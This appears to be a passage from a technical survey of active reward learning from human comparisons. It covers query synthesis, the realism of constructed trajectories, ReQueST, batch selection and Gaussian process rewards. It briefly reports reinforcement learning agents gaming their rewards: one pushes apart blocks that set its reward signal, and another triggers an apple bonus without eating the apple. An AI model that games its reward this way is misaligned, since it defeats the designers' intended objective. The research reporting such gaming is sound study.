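| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Chosen scenes beat a single scene in every environment, and in the maze, adding more demonstrations from the same scene did not significantly help. Random scenes did slightly better than chosen ones for Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots, but the differences are within the standard errors, so the two methods are probably about equal for these robots. Most of the benefit for them seems to come from seeing several scenes, rather than from how the scenes are picked. For Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, well ahead of every method that learned a reward.

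These results may understate the value of scene choice for comparisons. A person can demonstrate only in scenes where she is able to act, but she can compare two trajectories just by watching them, so a program that asks for comparisons can choose from more scenes. However, such a program may depend less on the scene, because it can also learn more from an ordinary one by choosing better trajectories.

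### The cost of a nested search

CRED has to plan again in every scene it considers. If it tries 20 scenes and plans for 10 weight vectors in each, it makes 200 plans and scores 900 pairs to produce one question. At one second per plan, the planning takes more than three minutes on one processor. If each plan requires ten minutes of reinforcement learning, the planning takes 33 hours. The belief changes after every answer, so the gains from the previous search are out of date and CRED has to search again.

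Tung and colleagues list this heavy computation as a limitation in both papers and suggest running it in parallel. That works well for the plans within a scene but less well for the scenes themselves, because Bayesian optimisation uses each result to choose the next scene. Searching over the scene and trajectories together, as Sadigh does, avoids the nesting, but Tung and colleagues expect it to need more computation in their setting because every change to the scene also changes which trajectories are possible.

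### Scenes the robot will never meet

Information gain does not account for how likely a scene is. CRED might generate several questions about how a customer feels about brick paths when the delivery area has none. If the reward is a weighted sum of the given features, such questions only waste time. But people may also misjudge scenes they find strange, and the response model assumes that they answer equally reliably in every scene.

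The simplest remedy is to restrict the search. Bıyık and Sadigh excluded the other agents' actions from it for realism. CRED's autoencoder probably has a similar effect, since decoding a compressed description tends to produce grids that resemble the training examples. Ellis and colleagues keep the questions in the training environment but score them by how well the answers determine what the robot should do in the environment where it will work.

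A robot can also wait until it is in use to ask its questions. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) has the robot ask a person to choose between two possible actions in the state it has just reached, and aims for high reward with few interruptions. Every question then concerns a real situation, but the robot can't set up a situation because it would be informative. It may also meet a rare danger before it has learned what the person would want.

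### Preferences that depend on the scene

Moving questions between scenes works only if the weights stay the same. Tung and colleagues state this assumption in the 2025 paper, but they also say that preferences can vary with context.

Some changes in behaviour are consistent with the assumption. They mention a user who lets the robot cross grass to save a lot of time but not to save a little, which is what fixed weights on grass and time predict.

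A driver who wants more distance in the rain does break it, as does the earlier driver who is careful only at weekends. Suppose her angle is 30 degrees on a dry road and 60 degrees on a wet one, and she never errs. The program's first query uses a dry road and a threshold of 45 degrees, and she picks the faster trajectory. The next two queries use a wet road and thresholds of 22.5 and 33.75 degrees, and she picks the slower trajectory both times. The program now places her angle between 33.75 and 45 degrees, which is wrong for both roads. If it had stayed on the dry road, it would have learned her correct angle for dry roads but nothing about wet ones.

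The designer can fix this by adding a feature for distance in the rain, with its own weight. On a dry road, that component of ψ is 0 for every pair of trajectories, so the program can learn the new weight only by choosing a wet road.

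## Keeping constructed trajectories realistic and safe

The more freedom a program has in constructing questions, the stranger they can get, which can make them hard for people to answer. This caused the best-known failure of query synthesis. In 1992, Baum and Lang had people answer a program's questions about handwritten digits, and the program did worse than a simple rule that asked no questions.

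### The edge between a 5 and a 7

The experiment built on a method that had worked well when a computer gave the answers. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, describes a program for recovering a neural network whose hidden units each divide the input space with a plane. The program takes two examples with different labels, so that at least one plane must cross the line between them, and queries the label of the midpoint. Each answer halves the segment that could contain the crossing. After finding one point on the plane, the program searches nearby until it has as many points as there are inputs, then solves for the plane. It learned functions with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, whereas ordinary training had got stuck at 90% after 150 hours.

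The midpoint between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7 is a blend of the two. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) recounts how Baum and Lang tested such blends on people. They expected many errors if they kept flashing blends on the screen and asking for labels, so they let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on the one that seemed to be right at the edge of recognisability. The program used these choices to compute a plane separating the two digits.

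Three ordinary learning algorithms, which received extra labelled examples instead, all did better. A baseline that put the plane halfway between the two starting images, perpendicular to the line joining them, also did better. Only a randomly oriented plane through the midpoint did worse.

One likely reason is that the calculation magnifies small errors. In two dimensions, the program draws a line through two points. If the points are 1 unit apart and the person misplaces each by half a unit, in opposite directions perpendicular to the line, the line turns by 45 degrees.

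Later accounts disagree about what went wrong. Settles blames the images, many of which contained no recognisable symbol. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, blame the questions' closeness to the boundary between digits. People gave very inconsistent answers about blurs midway between two digits, and psychologists had found that people are generally inconsistent about where a category ends. A better image generator would solve the first problem but not the second, because the search moves towards the boundary however natural the images look. Baum and Lang's own explanation fits the second account better, since they suggested that finding the boundary was beyond human ability.

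Many researchers concluded that query synthesis doesn't work with people. Bary objects that scanning for a boundary is an unnatural task and that better questions are easy to think of. The program also ignored ordinary labelled examples it could have used alongside its queries. The objection is fair, because a single algorithm with an awkward interface is weak evidence against query synthesis in general.

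One obvious fix is to let people answer "I don't know", as Angluin and colleagues do. They then accept either label for that item from the finished classifier, since nobody could say which is right. The other is to use local queries, which Bary studies. These change a natural example only slightly, for instance by replacing one word in a sentence. A robot could similarly make small changes to a recorded drive, but these would rarely produce a near-collision.

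### What "realistic" can mean for a trajectory

The objection that synthesised queries can be unrecognisable images mostly doesn't apply when a program constructs trajectories by running controls through an accurate simulator, because the car could follow every one of them. The person also only has to say which of two trajectories she prefers, not identify what each one is.

The objection about boundaries still applies, because a program that keeps halving the range of possible weights moves towards questions on which the person answering is indifferent. Unlike the digit program, it can make the two trajectories differ more, as far as the dynamics allow, without changing where the question divides that range.

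Many bad questions are still possible. A trajectory can have any one of three properties without the others: it obeys the dynamics, it resembles behaviour that would actually occur, or a person can judge it.

| What the person sees | Obeys the dynamics | Would occur | She can judge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking with 6 m to spare | yes | yes | yes |
| Braking just in time to avoid a crash | yes | rarely | yes |
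| Merging at 24.9 instead of 25.1 mph | yes | yes | no |
| Steering from full left to full right every half second | yes | no | no |
| Appearing in a ditch without having driven there | no | no | yes |

The steering example shows why feasibility is not enough. Suppose the program compares this trajectory with one in which the car swerves more slowly. Because the features are summed over all the time steps, the totals may differ a lot, so the response model predicts a clear answer. But the person sees two cars out of control and may not clearly prefer either one.

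A filter can also be too strict. If it allowed only typical driving, it would throw out the near-collision question, which is one of the most useful, even though anyone could answer it.

### Informative questions have no reason to look normal

Katz and colleagues point out that neither volume removal nor information gain directly favors realistic trajectories. They give the example of a driving question chosen by information gain. In one trajectory, the car repeatedly crashes into another car. In the other, it leaves the road and then backs up until it is level with its starting point.

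Choosing between a trajectory that collides and one that leaves the road would give some information about how the person weighs collisions against staying on the road. The search probably ends up at such pairs because extreme behaviour makes the feature difference ψ large, and the logistic model has no term that makes answers less reliable when both trajectories are bizarre.

Their remedy is to show the best plan for each of two plausible weight vectors, which the disagreement criterion selects. This excludes repeated crashes as long as no plausible weights favour them. However, whether a plan is sensible also depends on the features it optimises. Their four hand-coded features measure only lane keeping, speed, heading and closeness to the other car, so a plan can brake and turn as abruptly as the controls allow.

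Realistic questions were especially important to Katz and colleagues because they also used the answers to train their neural network feature. With a linear reward and the right features, an answer about a crash still helps with ordinary driving, because the same weights apply to both, but a neural network trained on answers about crashes may learn very little about lane changes.

The learned feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. But every participant answered the same kind of question, so the study can't show that realism caused the improvement. We also can't infer from one strange pair how often information gain produces such pairs.

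### ReQueST: adding realism to the score

Another approach makes realism part of what the program maximises. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). The method is meant for environments where nobody has written down the dynamics, so the program has to learn its own simulator.

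ReQueST shows a person one trajectory at a time, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing pairs of trajectories. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons would also work in principle, but they did not test this.

The program first gathers trajectories by acting at random and trains a generative model on them, which estimates how probable a trajectory is:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

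Here τ is the trajectory, s₀ its starting state, and a₀, a₁ and so on the actions. The program then looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is an acquisition function and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one trajectory has J = 0.9 and log p = −50, and another has J = 0.5 and log p = −20. With λ = 0 the program shows the first. With λ = 0.02 the scores are −0.1 and 0.1, so it shows the second.

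The formula for p(τ) contains no probability for the actions, so the realism term mainly enforces the dynamics and does much less to make the behaviour typical. It penalises unusual starting states and changes of state that the actions wouldn't cause, but not actions that nobody would take. Steering from full left to full right can therefore score as well as driving straight, if the model predicts the effects of both equally well.

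At λ = 0, the program chooses both the states and the actions, so the car can appear anywhere. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, it chooses only the actions (and possibly the starting state) and computes the later states from the learned dynamics. This is the same as Sadigh's search over controls, except that the simulator is learned rather than programmed.

For each round of labels, the program constructs four trajectories, one per acquisition function. The last column describes what the trajectories looked like in a car racing game.

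| The trajectory maximises | Purpose | In the racing game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| uncertainty about the labels | get labels that are likely to change the reward model | drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| predicted reward | find bad behaviour that the model rates highly | drives along the road and takes a turn |
| negative predicted reward | collect examples of unsafe states | leaves the road as quickly as possible |
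| distance from earlier trajectories | cover behaviour the model has not seen | stays still |

The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks that train on the same labels but start from different random weights. Each network gives a probability for every label, and the program averages these probabilities across the networks. It measures uncertainty by how far the individual predictions are from that average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

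Written out, this is the same formula as the sampled estimate of information gain, with the four networks in place of the sampled weight vectors. The ensemble is the weak point because four networks trained on the same data may all assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Reddy and colleagues include the search for novel trajectories partly because the uncertainty estimates are poor early in training.

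### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and the racing game, with simulated users giving all the labels. The baselines collected trajectories by acting in the training environment, either at random or to maximise the current reward estimate.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines didn't learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

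Much of this gap comes from the set-up, which kept the baselines away from the trap during training. When the researchers tested the digits and navigation models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. But it beat them in the racing game, where training and testing began from the same kinds of state, because the baselines rarely left the road and so saw few unsafe states.

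Actively searching for trajectories also helped. ReQueST needed fewer labels than random sampling from the generative model in the digit and navigation tasks, and did significantly better in the racing game. The experiments did not compare ReQueST with a method that picks the best of many random trajectories.

The best λ was an intermediate value for digits, 0 for navigation and ∞ for racing. In the navigation task, each question was a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map. The agent would need more than 140 steps at full speed to reach the opposite corner, so the dynamics did not constrain these questions at all. They still worked because the simulated user looked only at where the jump ended.

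In the racing task, the researchers still found the trajectories incomprehensible after adding the realism term with a high λ, so they had to start each trajectory from a recorded state and restrict the learned dynamics model's transitions between states.

The digit task resembles Baum and Lang's, but it can't be used to answer their objection because the simulated user was a program that could label any image, however blurred, by comparing it with similar known digits. Still, the constructed images that maximised uncertainty looked coherent but ambiguous. This suggests that a generative model can remove the meaningless shapes, but that examples on a boundary will still be difficult to label.

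### A test with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The task was to collect three apples in a 3D arena, seen from the agent's point of view. In one version the agent could fall off the edge, and in the other it had to avoid touching two blocks, because the distance between them controlled the reward signal.

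Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the program learned a simulator from about 10 million frames of video. For the reward, people watched short clips and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. They first drew curves for 500 trajectories with random actions, then for 200 that the program constructed, half to maximise the predicted reward and half to minimise it. Drawing all the curves took 10 person-hours.

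In the arena with the edge, training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training with a standard reinforcement learning method. Even in its best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the unsafe events under ReQueST were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent, which received the true rewards, collected all three.

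In the version with the blocks, the standard agent learned to push them apart to raise its reward and barely attempted the task. Only ReQueST completed the task.

These results show that people can give useful feedback on generated trajectories, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of the 200 constructed ones. An agent trained only on random trajectories with the same amount of feedback might have done nearly as well. Performance levelled off after about 250 curves from random and constructed trajectories combined.

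The agent's performance depended heavily on the kind of feedback. With good, unsafe and neutral labels, as in the original method, it barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories showed it eating an apple, so the reward model had very few good examples to learn from.

Unrecognisable images were also a problem again. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a 0 both when they couldn't tell what was happening and when the view was clear but contained no apples. An "I don't know" answer would have distinguished these cases. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor video was the main cause of the reward model's mistakes, though they don't rule out the difficulty of drawing consistent curves.

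### Showing a trajectory and executing it

A simulated crash hurts nobody, so a program that only shows trajectories can do without the safety filter that a real robot would need.

With a learned simulator, though, collecting the data can be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues let their agents act at random, which may take them into unsafe states. They argue that the risk arises only once, because the same simulator can serve many tasks, and suggest safe demonstrations as an alternative. Rahtz and colleagues tested that alternative by discarding every exploratory trajectory that contained an accident and repeating the training and feedback. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe.

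This probably worked because the contractors often came close to the edge without falling. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe behaviour becomes unsafe almost instantly. They suggest training on plastic cups and hoping the simulator generalises. The person must also be able to recognise danger on a screen, which may be hard if the harm is subtle or comes much later.

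Asking safe questions doesn't guarantee that the robot will act safely. Showing the person trajectories that maximise predicted reward helps, because she can correct errors in the predictions before the robot acts. In the navigation task, the first such trajectories ended far beyond the goal, and labelling them neutral fixed the error.

But this check covers only the learned part of the reward. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the program gave when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The search for constructed trajectories used only the learned reward, so it did not favor trajectories that would expose this trick.

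In principle, a designer could test the finished agent in the learned simulator before running it on a robot. Rahtz and colleagues found that their simulator didn't stay coherent long enough or match the arena closely enough for this. They chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena, which was harmless because the arena was also a computer simulation. With a physical robot, that step would risk the accidents the method was meant to avoid.

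### Pairs from other generative models

Better generators should reduce the number of unrecognisable queries. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes using generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new examples resembling a dataset, to construct queries for deep learning. More recent work uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a motion by removing the noise in small steps.

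In *RoDiF* (2026), a robot's controller is a diffusion model. It generates two trajectories, a person says which is better, and the method uses the answer to adjust the controller directly, without a separate reward function. The trajectories should look like what the robot would do, since they come from its controller. But a pair sampled this way isn't necessarily informative, and a competent controller will rarely produce a near-collision to ask about.

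The update also assumes that every action in the preferred trajectory is probably better than the matching action in the other one. With 50 time steps, one answer becomes 50 training comparisons, although the person gave at most one bit of information. If she preferred a trajectory despite one harsh stop, the update would encourage the stop as well.

A diffusion model can also learn the reward instead of generating motions. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one on trajectory pairs from an existing dataset. Fifty randomly chosen pairs gave about the same performance as the full set of 2,000. Additional pairs did not always help, possibly because some labels were ambiguous. In tasks like these, constructing the questions could reduce the number of answers needed by a few dozen at most.

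## Sampled pools, batches and the time needed to compute a query

A person can often answer a comparison in a few seconds, but a computer can take minutes to construct one. Bıyık and Sadigh measured average times of 79 to 189 seconds per question for Sadigh's continuous search in five simulated tasks. Even at 79 seconds, 60 questions would keep the person waiting for an hour and 19 minutes. Many programs therefore use a sampled pool, generating many feasible pairs at random and asking about the one with the highest score.

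### Sampling instead of searching

The program can refill a sampled pool, unlike a fixed one, but it can't improve a promising pair by slightly adjusting the controls, whereas a continuous search can.

Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs. A pool of that size has a 99% chance of containing at least one of the best 0.001% of pairs that the sampling method can produce, but ranking that high does not guarantee that a pair is a good query. If only one pair in ten million is worth asking about, the chance that the pool contains one is 5%. A larger pool raises that chance, but scoring time grows in proportion to pool size.

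Half a million pairs cover the possible controls very thinly. In the tasks that Biyik and colleagues used in 2024, the controls for a pair consist of 8 numbers for a robot that tosses an object, 20 for driving and 266 for a Fetch arm. A grid of 500,000 points would have about five levels per number for tossing and fewer than two for driving. However, the pool only has to cover the feature differences ψ, and with four features 500,000 points would allow 79 values for each angle of ψ. The pool also doesn't need a trajectory that completes the task, because comparisons between poor trajectories can reveal the weights too.

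Random controls may not spread the features evenly. In their Gaussian process experiments, Bıyık and colleagues found that most random driving trajectories drifted a little forward and backward, and that most random tosses missed the object. So they built their test set by rejecting any trajectory whose features were too close to those already chosen. Their pool of questions still came from unfiltered random controls, and the same filter might have improved it.

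### Ten questions at a time

Scoring 500,000 pairs after every answer is also slow, so Bıyık and Sadigh chose questions in batches of ten. The person answers all ten before the program updates its estimate of the reward function. If several people share the same preferences, they can answer different questions in parallel.

The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to make a poor batch because they are often nearly the same question. In the noise-free car example, all ten would have thresholds near 45 degrees, and together their answers would give little more than one bit. Ten evenly spaced thresholds would narrow the angle to 8.2 degrees. Ten questions asked one after another, each in the middle of the remaining range, would narrow it to 0.09 degrees, and just four would narrow it more than the evenly spaced batch. Batching should lose less information when there are more features, since the questions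 in a batch can test different trade-offs.

A continuous search would make the repetition worse. Small changes to the controls barely change the score, so ten searches could return nearly the same query ten times. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore used sampling instead.

Finding the best batch exactly is out of the question. Even if the program keeps only the 200 highest-scoring pairs, they form about 2.25 × 10^16 possible batches of ten. At a million batches per second, checking them all would take 700 years. Bıyık and Sadigh tested four shortcuts, all of which start from the scores of the individual pairs:

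- **Greedy selection** takes the ten pairs with the highest scores.
- **Medoid selection** sorts the 200 best pairs into ten clusters by their ψ and takes the most central pair from each. It doesn't use the cluster's average ψ, because there may be no pair of trajectories with that ψ.
- **Boundary medoid selection** does the same, but only with pairs on the outer surface of the cloud of ψ vectors.
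- **Successive elimination** finds the two pairs whose ψ vectors are closest, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

Suppose a program must select two questions from three candidates with scores of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40, and the two highest-scoring candidates are almost identical. Greedy selection keeps both. Successive elimination drops the one with 0.48 and keeps the one with 0.40, which probably adds more information than a near-duplicate would.

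In the artificial task where the features equal the controls, successive elimination did best on average and greedy selection did worst. The three methods that spread out their questions all beat greedy selection significantly, and successive elimination also beat medoid selection. The other differences were too small to be sure of after ten runs.

The guarantee for batches is weaker than the one for single questions. Greedy selection and successive elimination always keep the highest-scoring pair in the pool. For a batch of ten, the bound is derived as if the other nine pairs removed no volume, so it allows ten times as many questions. If the best strategy removes some amount of volume with ten questions, the batch methods are guaranteed to remove 90% of that amount after about 230 questions, compared with about 23 for questions chosen one at a time. In practice they do much better, because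 the other nine answers also remove volume.

### Where the time goes

The table gives the average number of seconds per question in Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 experiments and in the 2024 experiments. The batch columns show successive elimination for 2018 and determinantal point processes, a newer selection method, for 2024.

| Task | Continuous search, 2018 | Batch, 2018 | Continuous search, 2024 | Batch, 2024 |
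| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 36.4 | 2.9 |
| Lunar Lander (spacecraft) | 177.4 | 4.1 | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 | 146.3 | 2.9 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 | 2.9 |
| Fetch arm | not tested | not tested | too slow to run | 3.4 |

Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison may be biased, because they sampled the pool in advance for the batch methods while the continuous search had to find new trajectories for every question. They reply that sampling is easy to run in parallel, and that picking questions one at a time would be slow even with a ready-made pool, because the program would have to sample from the belief and search the pool again after every answer.

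That second argument implies that much of the saving comes from the batches, not the pool. The batch figures are averages over ten questions, so a batch of driving questions took about 29 seconds in 2024. The selection rule made little difference to the time, which suggests that most of it was spent sampling the belief and scoring the pool. If so, a program that picked a single question from the pool would also need nearly 29 seconds, compared with 36 for the continuous search. The pool alone would therefore save little time for driving but much more for Swimmer, where a question would take about 29 seconds instead of 146.

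Biyik and colleagues also plotted learning against time over the first four minutes, and the batch method was clearly ahead, but the plot appears to include only computing time. On computing time alone, the batch method gets through 12.6 times as many driving questions as the continuous search. If a person needs ten seconds to answer each question, the ratio falls to about 3.6.

### When the continuous search learned worse

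The continuous search was slow, and on Lunar Lander and Tosser it also learned less per question than the batch methods. Bıyık and Sadigh attribute this to the non-convex search, but the volume removal score could also be the cause. In the 2024 paper, the same search still did badly on these two tasks with information gain as the score, so the search is the more likely cause.

The continuous search likely fails on Tosser because, when the robot misses the object, a small change in its movements doesn't affect where the object goes. Most of the features then stay the same, and the search has little or no gradient to follow. The number of controls can't explain the failure, because the search has only eight to adjust, plus the starting state. A pool of 500,000 random pairs will contain some hits by luck. The continuous search could start from the best pair in the pool, but Bıyık and Sadigh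 don't report trying this.

### What ten people taught the program

The ten participants in Bıyık and Sadigh's study answered 150 questions about tossing and 150 about driving, all chosen by successive elimination. They were told to aim for safe and efficient driving, which may partly explain why their driving preferences were so similar. Even so, one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The estimates of these two participants' weights were less certain than the others'.

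For tossing, participants could choose either of two baskets as the target, and their preferences varied more. Three preferred the nearer basket. Some who preferred the farther one wanted the robot to throw the object far away rather than into the nearer basket, because a long throw was at least an attempt at the right target.

The learned rewards produced sensible driving after about 70 answers and reasonable tossing after about 100. The study shows that the method can pick up individual differences. It had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether people would have needed fewer answers if the program had constructed each question separately.

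### Determinantal point processes

Successive elimination uses scores only to decide which of two neighbours to discard, so it may keep an isolated but fairly uninformative question. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection that makes subsets with dissimilar members more likely. Choosing a batch with a DPP takes both information and variety into account. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) proposed this method, mainly for classification, and the 2024 paper applies it to trajectories.

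The method measures the similarity of questions i and j by

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / (2σ²)),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical questions have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0. The method then builds a table of numbers

L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j,

where q_i is the information gain of question i. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of this table that belongs to its questions. For a batch of two, the determinant is

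q_i² q_j² (1 − S_ij²),

which is large when both questions are informative and small when they are alike. In geometric terms, each question is an arrow whose length is its information gain. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction enclose very little area, however long they are.

Suppose questions 1, 2 and 3 have information gains of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.30 bits, and the first two are nearly the same.

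| Batch | Similarity | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Questions 1 and 3 make the most probable batch, even though question 3 is the least informative by itself.

A batch drawn at random from this distribution could still be poor, so the program looks for the most probable batch. Finding it exactly is NP-hard. The 2019 paper gives an algorithm whose batch of k questions is at least 1/e^k times as probable as the most probable batch, or about 1/22,000 for ten questions. The 2024 experiments use a faster greedy method with an even weaker guarantee. It starts with the most informative question and repeatedly adds the question that gives the largest determinant. In the example, it picks question 1 and then question 3, which together are the most probable batch.

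Biyik and colleagues tested the batch methods on five tasks, with 100 random reward functions each. The simulated users answered 60 questions, or 90 for Lunar Lander, and never made mistakes. The DPP method was significantly better than all the others in every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination did best. Greedy selection came last overall. A random search that tried to maximise the joint information of the whole batch came third, but it had only as much time as the slowest other method.

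Swapping the two trajectories in a pair turns ψ into −ψ without changing the question, but the similarity formula gives the two versions a low similarity. In a random pool, near mirror images are as common as near copies, so a batch could contain almost the same question twice with the options reversed. Medoid selection and successive elimination have the same flaw, since they also compare ψ vectors by distance. Computing the distance from one pair's vector to both ψ and −ψ of the other, and using the smaller, could fix this.

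### Learning what a controller should minimise

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) use that fix in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, which tests both a pool and query synthesis. They want to tune a model predictive controller, which at every time step plans a sequence of actions that minimises an objective function, carries out the first action and plans again. The objective function is a reward with the sign reversed, and the program learns it from comparisons between trajectories.

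Their query-synthesis algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It picks a starting state as far as possible from the starting states of earlier questions.
2. It simulates a trajectory from that state with the controller learned so far.
3. It simulates another trajectory from the same state with a controller picked at random from a collection. This contains the ten controllers it began with and the ones it has learned since.
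4. It asks which trajectory is better, relearns the objective and adds the new controller to the collection.

The trajectories are new, but the algorithm never checks whether comparing them would be informative. It is closer to showing the plans of two competing reward functions than to Sadigh's search. El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that it can get stuck because nothing makes it explore.

Their alternative picks from 280 pairs that the ten original controllers generated. Its score for a pair is

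(0.5 − |P − 0.5|) × D,

where P is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. D adds the pair's distance from the nearest pair already labelled to the distance between its own two trajectories. The second distance is there because two identical trajectories always give P = 0.5, the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal. But since D is a sum, a pair of identical trajectories can still score well if it is far from every earlier question.

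The test system consisted of three masses joined by springs, with a controller pushing the outer two. A simple rule, rather than a person, chose the trajectory in which the masses settled sooner, and broke ties in favour of the one with the smaller maximum force. Both methods started with 20 labelled pairs and made 20 more queries. El Hasnaouy and colleagues then compared each learned controller with one trained on all 300 available pairs, using 200 starting states.

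| Controller | Labelled pairs | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Preferred to the 300-pair controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked from the pool | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Query synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |
| All pairs | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | |

Both methods also beat random questions. Picking from the pool did better on settling time, the main criterion. The controller it produced settled faster than the 300-pair controller from 66 starting states, compared with 37 for the controller from query synthesis. The other 61 of the query synthesis controller's 98 wins came from the tie-break.

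This is weak evidence against constructing pairs, because this algorithm doesn't optimise its pairs and the study covers a single system. In Info-Synth's controller-tuning experiment, by contrast, constructed pairs did at least as well as a sampled pool.

The count of 20 questions for each method is also too low. In every round, the program learned the objective twice from different starting points and kept the version whose longest settling time across ten test runs was shorter. El Hasnaouy and colleagues point out that a real person would need to answer another comparison per round to choose between the two versions, which would roughly double the number of questions.

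### Rewards that are not weighted sums

With a linear reward, a program can draw a thousand weight vectors and quickly compute the reward each one gives any trajectory. This is harder with more flexible rewards, which is another reason to choose queries from a pool.

Bıyık and colleagues model the reward with a Gaussian process instead of a list of weights. For any set of trajectories, it gives a predicted reward for each, the uncertainty of these predictions, and how they vary together. Trajectories with similar features get similar rewards, but the reward can rise and fall as a feature increases. They set the reward of one reference trajectory to 0 because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

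Information gain still works as a score. Suppose two trajectories have the same predicted reward, and let v be the variance of the difference between their rewards. The gain is then approximately

1 − √(c / (c + v)), with c = π ln 2 · σ² ≈ 2.2σ²,

where σ measures the noise in the person's judgement of each trajectory. With σ = 1, the gain is 0.05 bits if the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.56 bits if it has a standard deviation of 3. (The paper prints 2v where its own response model implies v, which makes questions look somewhat more informative than they are.)

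Bıyık and colleagues computed this gain for every pair in a pool of random trajectories, which took less time than a continuous search. In simulated driving and tossing tasks, the program learned faster from these questions than from random ones. The Gaussian process learned better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic. The linear model learned faster when the true reward was linear, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

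They then had ten people teach a Fetch robot the mini-golf game with eight targets. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, and didn't know where the targets were. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions, then rated the best shot under each learned reward on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Questions | Test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot |
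| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

With the Gaussian process, the chosen questions were significantly better than random ones. But the Gaussian process with random questions got higher ratings than the linear model with chosen ones, so in this game a suitable reward model seems to have mattered at least as much as good questions. The pool was easy to fill with only two features. Gaussian processes become slow with many features, and someone still has to choose those features.

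### Neural networks and recorded behaviour

A neural network can learn a reward directly from the robot's states, without hand-written features, but it has thousands of weights or more, which makes it hard to represent a probability distribution over them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to train several networks and query the pair of trajectories on which their predictions disagree most. This approach goes back to work such as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017).

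The pairs usually come from recorded behaviour, in many programs from a replay buffer, which stores what the robot has done during training. For example, *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026) repeatedly draws pairs from such a buffer as it fills and has a language model compare them. Training refreshes the pool without extra work, but the pool contains only what the robot has tried. Tung and colleagues object that this limits the variety of questions.

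A buffer can also make comparisons harder to interpret. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) mixes observations from different trajectories and task stages in the same question. El Hasnaouy and colleagues allow only comparisons between trajectories with the same starting state. Otherwise, a trajectory that starts at rest would beat any trajectory that has to bring the system to rest, and the comparison would not show how good the second trajectory is.

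Zhou and Biyik try to represent uncertainty with less computation than training several networks takes. Their program first trains one network on a few labelled pairs and finds the directions in which its weights moved most during training. It then keeps a Gaussian belief over 200 numbers that describe positions along those directions. The connections between the network's two hidden layers alone have 4,096 weights. A full covariance matrix for those weights would have almost 17 million entries, compared with 40,000 for the 200 numbers.

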